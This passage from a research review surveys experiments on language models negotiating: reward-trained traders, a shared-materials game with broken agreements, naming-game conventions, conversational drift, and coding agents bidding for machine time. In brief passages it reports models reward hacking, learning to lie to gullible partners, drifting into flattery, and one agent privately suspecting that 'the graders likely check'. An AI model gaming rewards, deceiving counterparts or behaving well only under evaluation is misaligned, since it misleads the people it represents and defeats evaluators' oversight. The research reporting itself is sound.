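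An earlier project, *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), reports the opposite tradeoff between number and quality of deals. It used reward training on 8- and 14-billion-parameter models that haggled over a single price. According to Tabacof and Joglekar, the reward stage recovered deals lost earlier in training but gave up some of the profit on each. Whether reward training yields more deals or better ones seems to depend on the model's initial weakness and on how the reward treats a failed negotiation.

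### Unfamiliar partners and unfamiliar goods

Trained models usually kept some of their advantage with partners they had not trained against. The 30-billion-parameter buyer was trained against a copy of its own starting model and then tested with GPT-5.4 as the seller. Its reward fell from 0.77 to 0.41, and its share of deals from 92 to 75 per cent. The reward for GPT-5.4 as the buyer also fell, from 0.40 to 0.18, so the new seller was harder for both buyers, and the trained buyer still earned about twice as much reward. The trained buyer also did better than other models against sellers instructed to beg, insult or refuse almost everything, although it earned only 0.12 against those that refused almost everything.

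An average score can hide how much a seller depends on its training partner. Tabacof and Joglekar trained one more 2.3-billion-parameter seller at ten times their lower rate. Its average score improved by 0.05, but it scored 0.175 higher with the OpenAI buyer than with Claude Sonnet 5, compared with gaps of 0.03 to 0.08 for the other sellers of that size. It had trained only against OpenAI models. Because the test used one buyer from each company, it is unclear whether the gap came from the model family or the particular model.

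The same seller also wrote badly. In 91.6 per cent of its turns, the text shown to the buyer included fragments of the code for its formal offer, and more than half of its turns began with "I appreciate". Even the 31-billion-parameter seller trained at the higher rate began 30 per cent of its turns the same way. This repetition is the narrowing that Liao and colleagues measured, and it was greater in the run with the most aggressive training.

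Gains were harder to judge on new goods. Tabacof and Joglekar held back one kind of contract from training, the sale of a used car, which had the same structure as the others but different terms. In a test on that contract with 128 games for each seller, only two of the eight gains were clearly above zero.

The ability to infer a partner's preferences may transfer to new games more easily than the ability to bargain. In *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation* (2026), a system built for the campsite game to estimate which goods the other side wants most beat uniform guessing on the 2017 dialogues without further training. But the Microsoft researchers found that a model's results were only weakly related to how well it knew its partner's preferences. Its results were related to how well it predicted the partner's next move, which the untrained 4-billion-parameter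 model did correctly only about 54 per cent of the time.

Researchers have also trained models against each other on tasks other than dividing quantities. *One Model, All Roles* (2026) criticises imitation of fixed demonstrations as static, because people learn social skills by talking and adapting. Its models played every part in simulated social situations and in the party game Werewolf, and learned to persuade and to seek compromise without human supervision. In some cases, they also learned to raise the reward without doing what it was meant to encourage.

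### The missing tests with people

In the experiments described here, only Liao and colleagues are known to have tested trained models with people, and the model they used is now several generations old. Piche and colleagues, Wang and colleagues, and Tabacof and Joglekar tested their agents only against other models, as did the SocialRL and 30-billion-parameter buyer studies.

The 2024 results suggest how much such tests can miss. In the cooperative game, the trained model reached a Pareto-optimal division in 89.6 per cent of games with its own copy but only 38.0 per cent of games with people. Some of the gap came from people who did not finish reading long messages and then entered the wrong items. A model partner processes the whole message, so training against models does not reward brevity.

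Lies and threats raise a different problem, because people can remember a bluff. The sellers that accepted the claim "I can go no higher", and the larger model that accepted that scissors beat rock, were frozen during training. Many people also refused to give in to the stubborn agents of 2017. An agent that says "final offer" in 43 per cent of its messages might do well with people, because it is also polite and sometimes does concede, or it might equally lose the deals that made its scores look good. Testing the same trained agent against people and against its training partners, with failed negotiations counted, would settle this. It would cost a few thousand dollars at the rates Liao and colleagues paid.

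## Language models negotiating without further training

Researchers can also have two language models negotiate without training them further. The models then rely on what they learned from general text and from their developers' training. Such experiments can show whether a shared human language is enough for the agents to understand each other, and whether they add conventions of their own.

### A shared pool and private projects

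Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, built a game in which two agents buy materials from the same pool. It holds 10 units of wood at $1 each, 10 of stone at $1.50 and 6 of gold at $3. Each agent has $18 to spend on at most two of the three materials, and leftover money is worth nothing. An agent scores by completing private projects, as in this scenario:

| Agent | Materials for one run of a project | Points per run |
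|---|---|---|
| A | 5 stone, 1 wood | 9 |
| A | 1 gold, 4 wood | 7 |
| A | 3 stone, 6 wood | 4 |
| B | 1 stone, 5 wood | 9 |
| B | 6 stone | 3 |
| B | 5 gold | 1 |

A game lasts four rounds. In each round, each agent can send up to five messages before the two submit their purchases separately. If their combined requests for any material exceed what the pool holds, both score zero. Each agent then sees what the other bought.

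The researchers measured conflict by dividing the highest possible joint score by the sum of what each agent could earn with the pool to itself. In the scenario above, either agent alone could run its 9-point project twice and earn 18. Together they can earn at most 19, for example 7 for A and 12 for B, so the ratio is 19 ÷ 36, or about 0.5. The other scenarios had ratios of about 0.8 and 1.0. At 1.0 both agents can get their best result at once, but they may still need to agree on a plan, because each may have several good options and some combinations exceed the supply.

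Three models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, played 720 games in all six possible pairings. The researchers used only scenarios that every model had solved on its first attempt when working alone with both agents' projects visible, so weak reasoning is unlikely to explain a pair's failures.

### What talk added

In a separate set of games, the agents bought materials without exchanging messages. The table shows the joint scores of pairs of copies of the same model with and without messages, as a percentage of the highest possible score.

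| Conflict ratio | Joint score without talk | Joint score with talk | Rounds within supply without talk | Rounds within supply with talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (strong conflict) | 18.0% | 63.2% | 21.8% | 69.5% |
| 0.8 | 29.0% | 75.3% | 33.0% | 81.2% |
| 1.0 (compatible goals) | 56.8% | 87.2% | 61.5% | 91.2% |

Under the strongest conflict, communication more than tripled the joint score, mostly because the agents stayed within the supply more often. In rounds where they did, they earned roughly 83 per cent of the maximum without communication and 91 per cent with it.

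Models from different companies communicated at least as well as copies of the same model. Under strong conflict, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini together earned 79.8 per cent of the maximum, while Claude earned 63.7 per cent with its own copy and GPT-5 mini 68.2 per cent. With compatible goals, pairs that included Qwen scored between what each model scored with its own copy. By contrast, the drones and ground vehicles that invented their own codes succeeded only 14 per cent of the time with partners from other training runs.

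Talk also helps individual players in a more competitive setting. In *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), four players fight over a map and only one can win. They can make deals in private and break them at will. Language-model agents won 22.2 per cent of their games. When the researchers barred an agent from negotiating, its win rate fell to 12.3 per cent.

### Why talk helped rivals in this game

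In Cao and colleagues' game, self-interested agents trained from scratch got no benefit from their symbols. Language models differ partly because they already know human language. A sentence like "I'll take two wood" has a meaning from the first round, so they don't have to discover a code while also learning to bargain.

The payoffs also differ. In the 2018 game, an agent lost nothing by making a greedy hidden proposal, but in the game with materials, an agent that takes more than it announced will often push the total over the supply and score zero itself. If A says it will buy 8 stone and 2 wood, and B believes it, B's best choice is to stay within the remaining 2 stone and 8 wood. A then does best to keep its word, so the announcement is what Farrell and Rabin call self-committing. The agents still disagree about which plan to adopt, but once they adopt one, neither gains by exceeding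 it.

The lack of communication also hurts agents much more here. Without talking, rivals exceeded the supply in about four rounds out of five and earned nothing in those rounds, whereas Cao and colleagues' self-interested agents still collected about three quarters of the maximum without communicating.

The language models could also see what their partner had bought, and they were only instructed to maximise their own score, not trained with rewards for doing so. Nobody has varied these features one at a time, so how much human language contributes is unknown. Noukhovitch and colleagues got competing agents to communicate without any human language by changing how the negotiation ended, which suggests that payoffs matter a good deal.

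### Agreements that did not hold

Even when they could talk, pairs of copies of the same model reached the highest joint score in only 33.0 per cent of rounds under strong conflict. This figure understates the agents' performance, because they were instructed to maximise their own scores. In the scenario above, running each agent's 9-point project once gives each agent 9 points. The total of 18 is below the highest joint score, but A has no reason to give up 2 points so that B can gain 3.

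When the agents' goals are compatible, this excuse no longer applies, because the best joint result is also the best for each agent. Pairs of copies still missed that result in about 30 per cent of rounds. Yao and colleagues trace the failures across their games to four causes.

Language models can negotiate less well without a shared history. In half of the games, the researchers wiped one agent's memory between rounds, so that it met its partner as a stranger. The share of rounds with the best joint result fell by 7.7 percentage points for Qwen and 6.3 for GPT-5 mini. Claude did slightly better with new partners, perhaps because it usually kept talking until it reached the message limit.

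Another weakness is that agents stick to early proposals. After a round that had gone tolerably but not as well as possible, they repeated exactly the same purchases 29 per cent of the time, but they almost never did so after exceeding the supply. Memory made this worse. With compatible goals, pairs of Qwen models that remembered earlier rounds repeated a mediocre plan in 31 of 51 cases, compared with 5 of 24 when one agent had lost its memory. Agents also accepted opening offers before either side had explained what it needed.

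Agents also fell back on equal splits. In 12.5 per cent of rounds, both bought the same amount of some material, and in about half of those rounds they missed the best joint result. If one agent needs 6 stone for its best project and the other needs 4, splitting 10 stone into 5 and 5 stops the first agent from running that project, even though the split sounds fair.

The last cause is that agents agreed on a plan and then bought something else. In one case, from the scenario in the table above, the agents had been discussing 5 stone each in the third round. B worked out that this would waste most of its stone and proposed to take 2 stone and 8 wood, leaving A with 8 stone and 2 wood. A, which was GPT-5 mini, checked the totals against the supply, accepted and bought exactly that.

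B then had to enter its own purchase. In its private reasoning, it started again from its list of projects, noticed that two runs of its best project would earn 18 points, and requested 2 stone and 10 wood. Together the two agents had requested 12 wood from a pool of 10, so both scored zero. If B had followed its own proposal, each would have earned 9 points.

Yao and colleagues call this "proposer amnesia". B's reasoning reflected some of the conversation, since it assumed that A had taken 5 to 8 stone "as discussed", but it did not mention A's 2 wood or B's own promise to stop at 8. B could not have gained by breaking that promise, because A had already submitted its purchase and any amount above 8 wood would cancel the round.

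This is a failure of conversational grounding. Both agents interpreted "8 wood" correctly, and A had confirmed the plan, but B did not treat the agreed number as a limit on its own purchase. The researchers used a language model to label the games. It marked a broken public commitment in 41.7 per cent of rounds that exceeded the supply and in 7.4 per cent of rounds with the best joint result. Its labels matched human judgement only moderately in the 40 rounds that people checked.

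The agents also misunderstood each other's words. Both had a project called "project_c", but with different requirements, and they could clear up the resulting confusion only some of the time. In one game, A stated what its own project_c needed, and B replied that project_c needed gold. Each assumed its own list of requirements was the only one, and they never resolved the misunderstanding. In another game, an agent noticed the same kind of confusion and explained its real requirements, and its partner accepted the corrected plan.

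### What fuller information changed

To test whether agents fail because they don't know each other's projects, the researchers ran another 120 games with Qwen and GPT-5 mini in which each agent's instructions listed both agents' projects. The table compares these with the same pair's ordinary games.

| Measure | Ordinary games | Both agents see all projects |
|---|---|---|
| Joint score, as a share of the maximum | 79.6% | 85.3% |
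| Rounds that exceeded the supply | 12.3% | 8.1% |
| Rounds with the best joint result | 52.9% | 50.0% |
| Equal splits that missed the best result | 5.0% | 1.7% |
| Mediocre plans repeated unchanged | 23.1% | 46.7% |
| Conflicting beliefs about the task | 37.5% | 1.0% |
| Broken public commitments | 14.8% | 13.8% |

The information almost eliminated misunderstandings about the task and lazy equal splits. It did not make the agents any better at keeping their word, and they stuck with mediocre plans twice as often. Yao and colleagues suggest that the agents settled on a plan early and then saw no reason to reconsider it. In a much smaller test of 12 games, the agents also learned each other's reward function, and the share of rounds with the best joint result rose to 64.6 per cent.

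Instructions had mixed effects. Telling Qwen and Claude to share their projects first raised their rate of best joint results from 20.7 to 28.8 per cent under strong conflict. Telling them to think about the other side's goals lowered it to 16.3 per cent. Each test used only 20 games, so neither change is certain.

It is unclear whether people would do better, since no human pairs played this game. In the conquest game, O'Neill and colleagues found that language-model agents followed through on 70.2 per cent of their agreements and people on 65.4 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. People there had strategic reasons to break deals, so their broken deals are only roughly comparable to B's self-defeating purchase. Models in both games were quick to accept first proposals. In the conquest game, they accepted an opening offer without a counter-offer in 67.6 per cent of their deals,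 compared with 56.3 per cent for people.

### Populations that settle on a name

The agents in these games used existing English. Other experiments test whether language models create new conventions where the language doesn't already have one. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, used the naming game, in which randomly paired agents each choose a name from the same list, gaining points if their choices match and losing points if they don't.

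The 24 agents chose from ten names, each a single letter. Each agent's prompt described its last five encounters but did not mention that the agent belonged to a group. With three of the four models tested, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the whole population was using the same letter by about the fifteenth round. The oldest model, Llama 2, took longer. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement.

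The process resembles the escape from babbling in reinforcement learning, although the models' settings never change. An agent nearly always repeats its choice after a match (99.4 per cent of the time in one test) and switches after a failure (97.3 per cent). A letter that happens to match a few times early on therefore spreads.

Some letters were more likely to win than others, even when a single agent with no history had no preference. One test used two names, M and Q, and agents that had failed twice. Those that had first chosen M against Q and then Q against M chose M next 84.8 per cent of the time. Those that had first chosen Q against M and then M against Q chose Q next only 45.1 per cent of the time. This kind of asymmetry led whole populations to favour M over many encounters.

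Biases shared by all copies of a model complicate the claim that the agents form conventions, because a convention in David Lewis's sense is arbitrary. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) proposes testing for arbitrariness by running the same system many times to see whether different groups settle on different outcomes. The populations that chose from ten letters pass this test, because different letters could win, although some won more often than others. But when Ashery and colleagues offered the whole alphabet, populations consistently settled on A. Individual agents already preferred that letter, so the agreement reflects their shared bias.

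*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) simulates the same kind of game in large populations on different networks of contacts. It uses each model's recorded probability of choosing either of two names after every possible history, rather than running live models.

The winning letter also refers to nothing. Each agent only has to match its partner, and neither has private information to pass on. The experiment shows how a group can come to share a symbol, but to invent a code, two negotiators would also need to give their symbols meanings.

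### Partners who learn to be brief

People form conventions that do carry information. In a repeated reference game, one person describes abstract figures so that another can pick them out. Over several rounds, long descriptions shrink to short labels that only the pair would understand. *Ad hoc conceptual pacts generalize to undiscussed objects* (2025) found that 163 pairs of people became faster and more accurate with figures they had discussed repeatedly. As the title indicates, the benefit extended to figures they had not discussed.

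Language models don't readily develop shorthand with a partner. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) cites earlier evidence that models which process images come close to human performance as listeners in such games but struggle to shorten their own descriptions as speakers. *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) reports that models learned to shorten their messages after training that rewarded success and penalised length. Penalising length alone made the messages shorter but less successful. Inherited language thus lets a model understand a partner's shorthand, but the model needs further training to invent shorthand well.

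### Long conversations that settle into a style

The way two models talk can change over a long conversation without any training. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate controversial topics for 20 turns, one side for and the other against. To measure how much two replies differed, they converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its content and style.

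When copies of the same model debated each other, their replies ended in a region typical of that model, whatever the topic. Conversations that began in similar places moved apart over successive turns. When two different models debated, their final replies were on average 23.6 per cent closer together than the final replies the two models gave when each debated a copy of itself.

Some models influenced their partners more than others. On a scale where 0 means a model ends where it would with its own copy and 1 means it ends where its partner would, GPT-4.1 nano averaged 0.67 and Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.27. Partners of Claude Haiku began to comment more on the conversation itself, as Claude Haiku does. Partners of GPT-4o mini, Gemini Flash Lite and Qwen 3.5 became more flattering.

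Gemini, GPT and Qwen models also tended to move towards neutral whichever side they had to argue, while Grok 4.1 held to a strong position. These debates had no payoffs, but an agent that softens its position just because the conversation is long would represent its side poorly in a negotiation.

Claude Opus 4 is an extreme case. Ko and Geiping describe Anthropic's 2025 finding that more than 90 per cent of its conversations with itself moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to symbols, with a very small vocabulary. The result looks like the broken English of Alice and Bob, but their drift came from reward training, which changes a model's parameters and so affects every later conversation. Claude's drift exists only in the text of one conversation and disappears when a new one begins.

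### Negotiators that remember

Agents with memory can carry an arrangement from one negotiation to the next. In *SCARCE*, Kumar, Abebe and colleagues (2026) gave five coding agents separate programming tasks, private deadlines and one shared machine. The agents bid credits for time on the machine, could message each other privately, and voted on the order. They worked through up to four tasks in a row and could save notes. Their instructions were to treat the bids as the main basis for deciding.

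Agents built on recent large models, such as Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3, added rules of their own. One proposed breaking ties by ascending task number, and another later cited this as the group's established rule. Some agreed to take turns at the front of the queue. One reasoned that "a commitment that only holds when it's free isn't a commitment" and gave up a place to repay an earlier favour.

These arrangements depended on memory. GLM-5.3 agents with notes formed coalitions in 27 per cent of negotiating rounds and traded favours in 18 per cent, while those without notes did neither. Some arrangements later broke down into bidding wars. Kumar and colleagues have not yet established whether the rules improved the agents' work.

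The researchers also found almost no change in wording from task to task. The share of new vocabulary fell from about 50 to 12 per cent, as one would expect in a long text about one subject. References to rules and commitments became more common with GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.

This is weak evidence about negotiating language, because the measurements cover the agents' private reasoning, not the messages they sent each other, where a private code would develop. The printed messages are in fluent English, but some would puzzle an outsider. In its 28th round, a Kimi K3 agent told a rival that its only hope was "the early-release cascade from the two windows ahead", meaning that the two agents before it might finish early. This resembles the shorthand that human partners develop, but the few printed messages cannot show how common it was.

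Agents have also produced such conventions outside planned experiments. Kumar and colleagues cite an investigation by the AI evaluation group METR of an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents turned a shared software store into a message board. The agents used words such as HOLD and VETO to manage shared files. They gave these ordinary English words a special function, but a person can still guess roughly what they mean.

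### What observation without training can show

These experiments are useful for showing what current models depend on, because researchers can remove one feature and see what changes. Rivals lost most of their joint score in the game with materials when they could not talk, and the coalitions in SCARCE disappeared when notes were removed. Because the models don't learn between games, researchers also avoid the unstable training that complicated attempts to reproduce Cao and colleagues' results.

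Establishing where a behaviour came from is harder. Barrie and Törnberg objected that the models in the naming-game study might have recognised the game from their training data and reproduced its known outcome, and that the rule for updating an agent's memory made consensus trivial. The original researchers answered in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that contamination is a real concern but does not rule out group dynamics that differ between models. The uneven odds for M and Q partly support them, since a model reproducing the textbook result would treat the two letters alike, but those odds still come from the model's training.

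Models can also recognise that they are in a test. In SCARCE, a GLM-5.3 agent whose deadline had run out wrote privately that "the graders likely check" whether it would ask for time it could not use. If an agent behaves well because it suspects a test, its behaviour reveals little about how it would negotiate on someone's behalf.

Because these experiments involve no further training, they also can't show which habits would last if the models were trained to score well. The models trained by Piche and colleagues stayed truthful while lying brought no benefit, and a small model learned to lie once it had a gullible partner and could gain from lying. Models that are honest with each other before being rewarded for winning may learn to lie just as easily.

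The findings also go out of date quickly. In SCARCE, newer large models traded favours and built coalitions, but small models and large models released before June 2026 did little of either. Yao and colleagues tested no flagship models, so the failure rates they found may not apply to the strongest models now in use.
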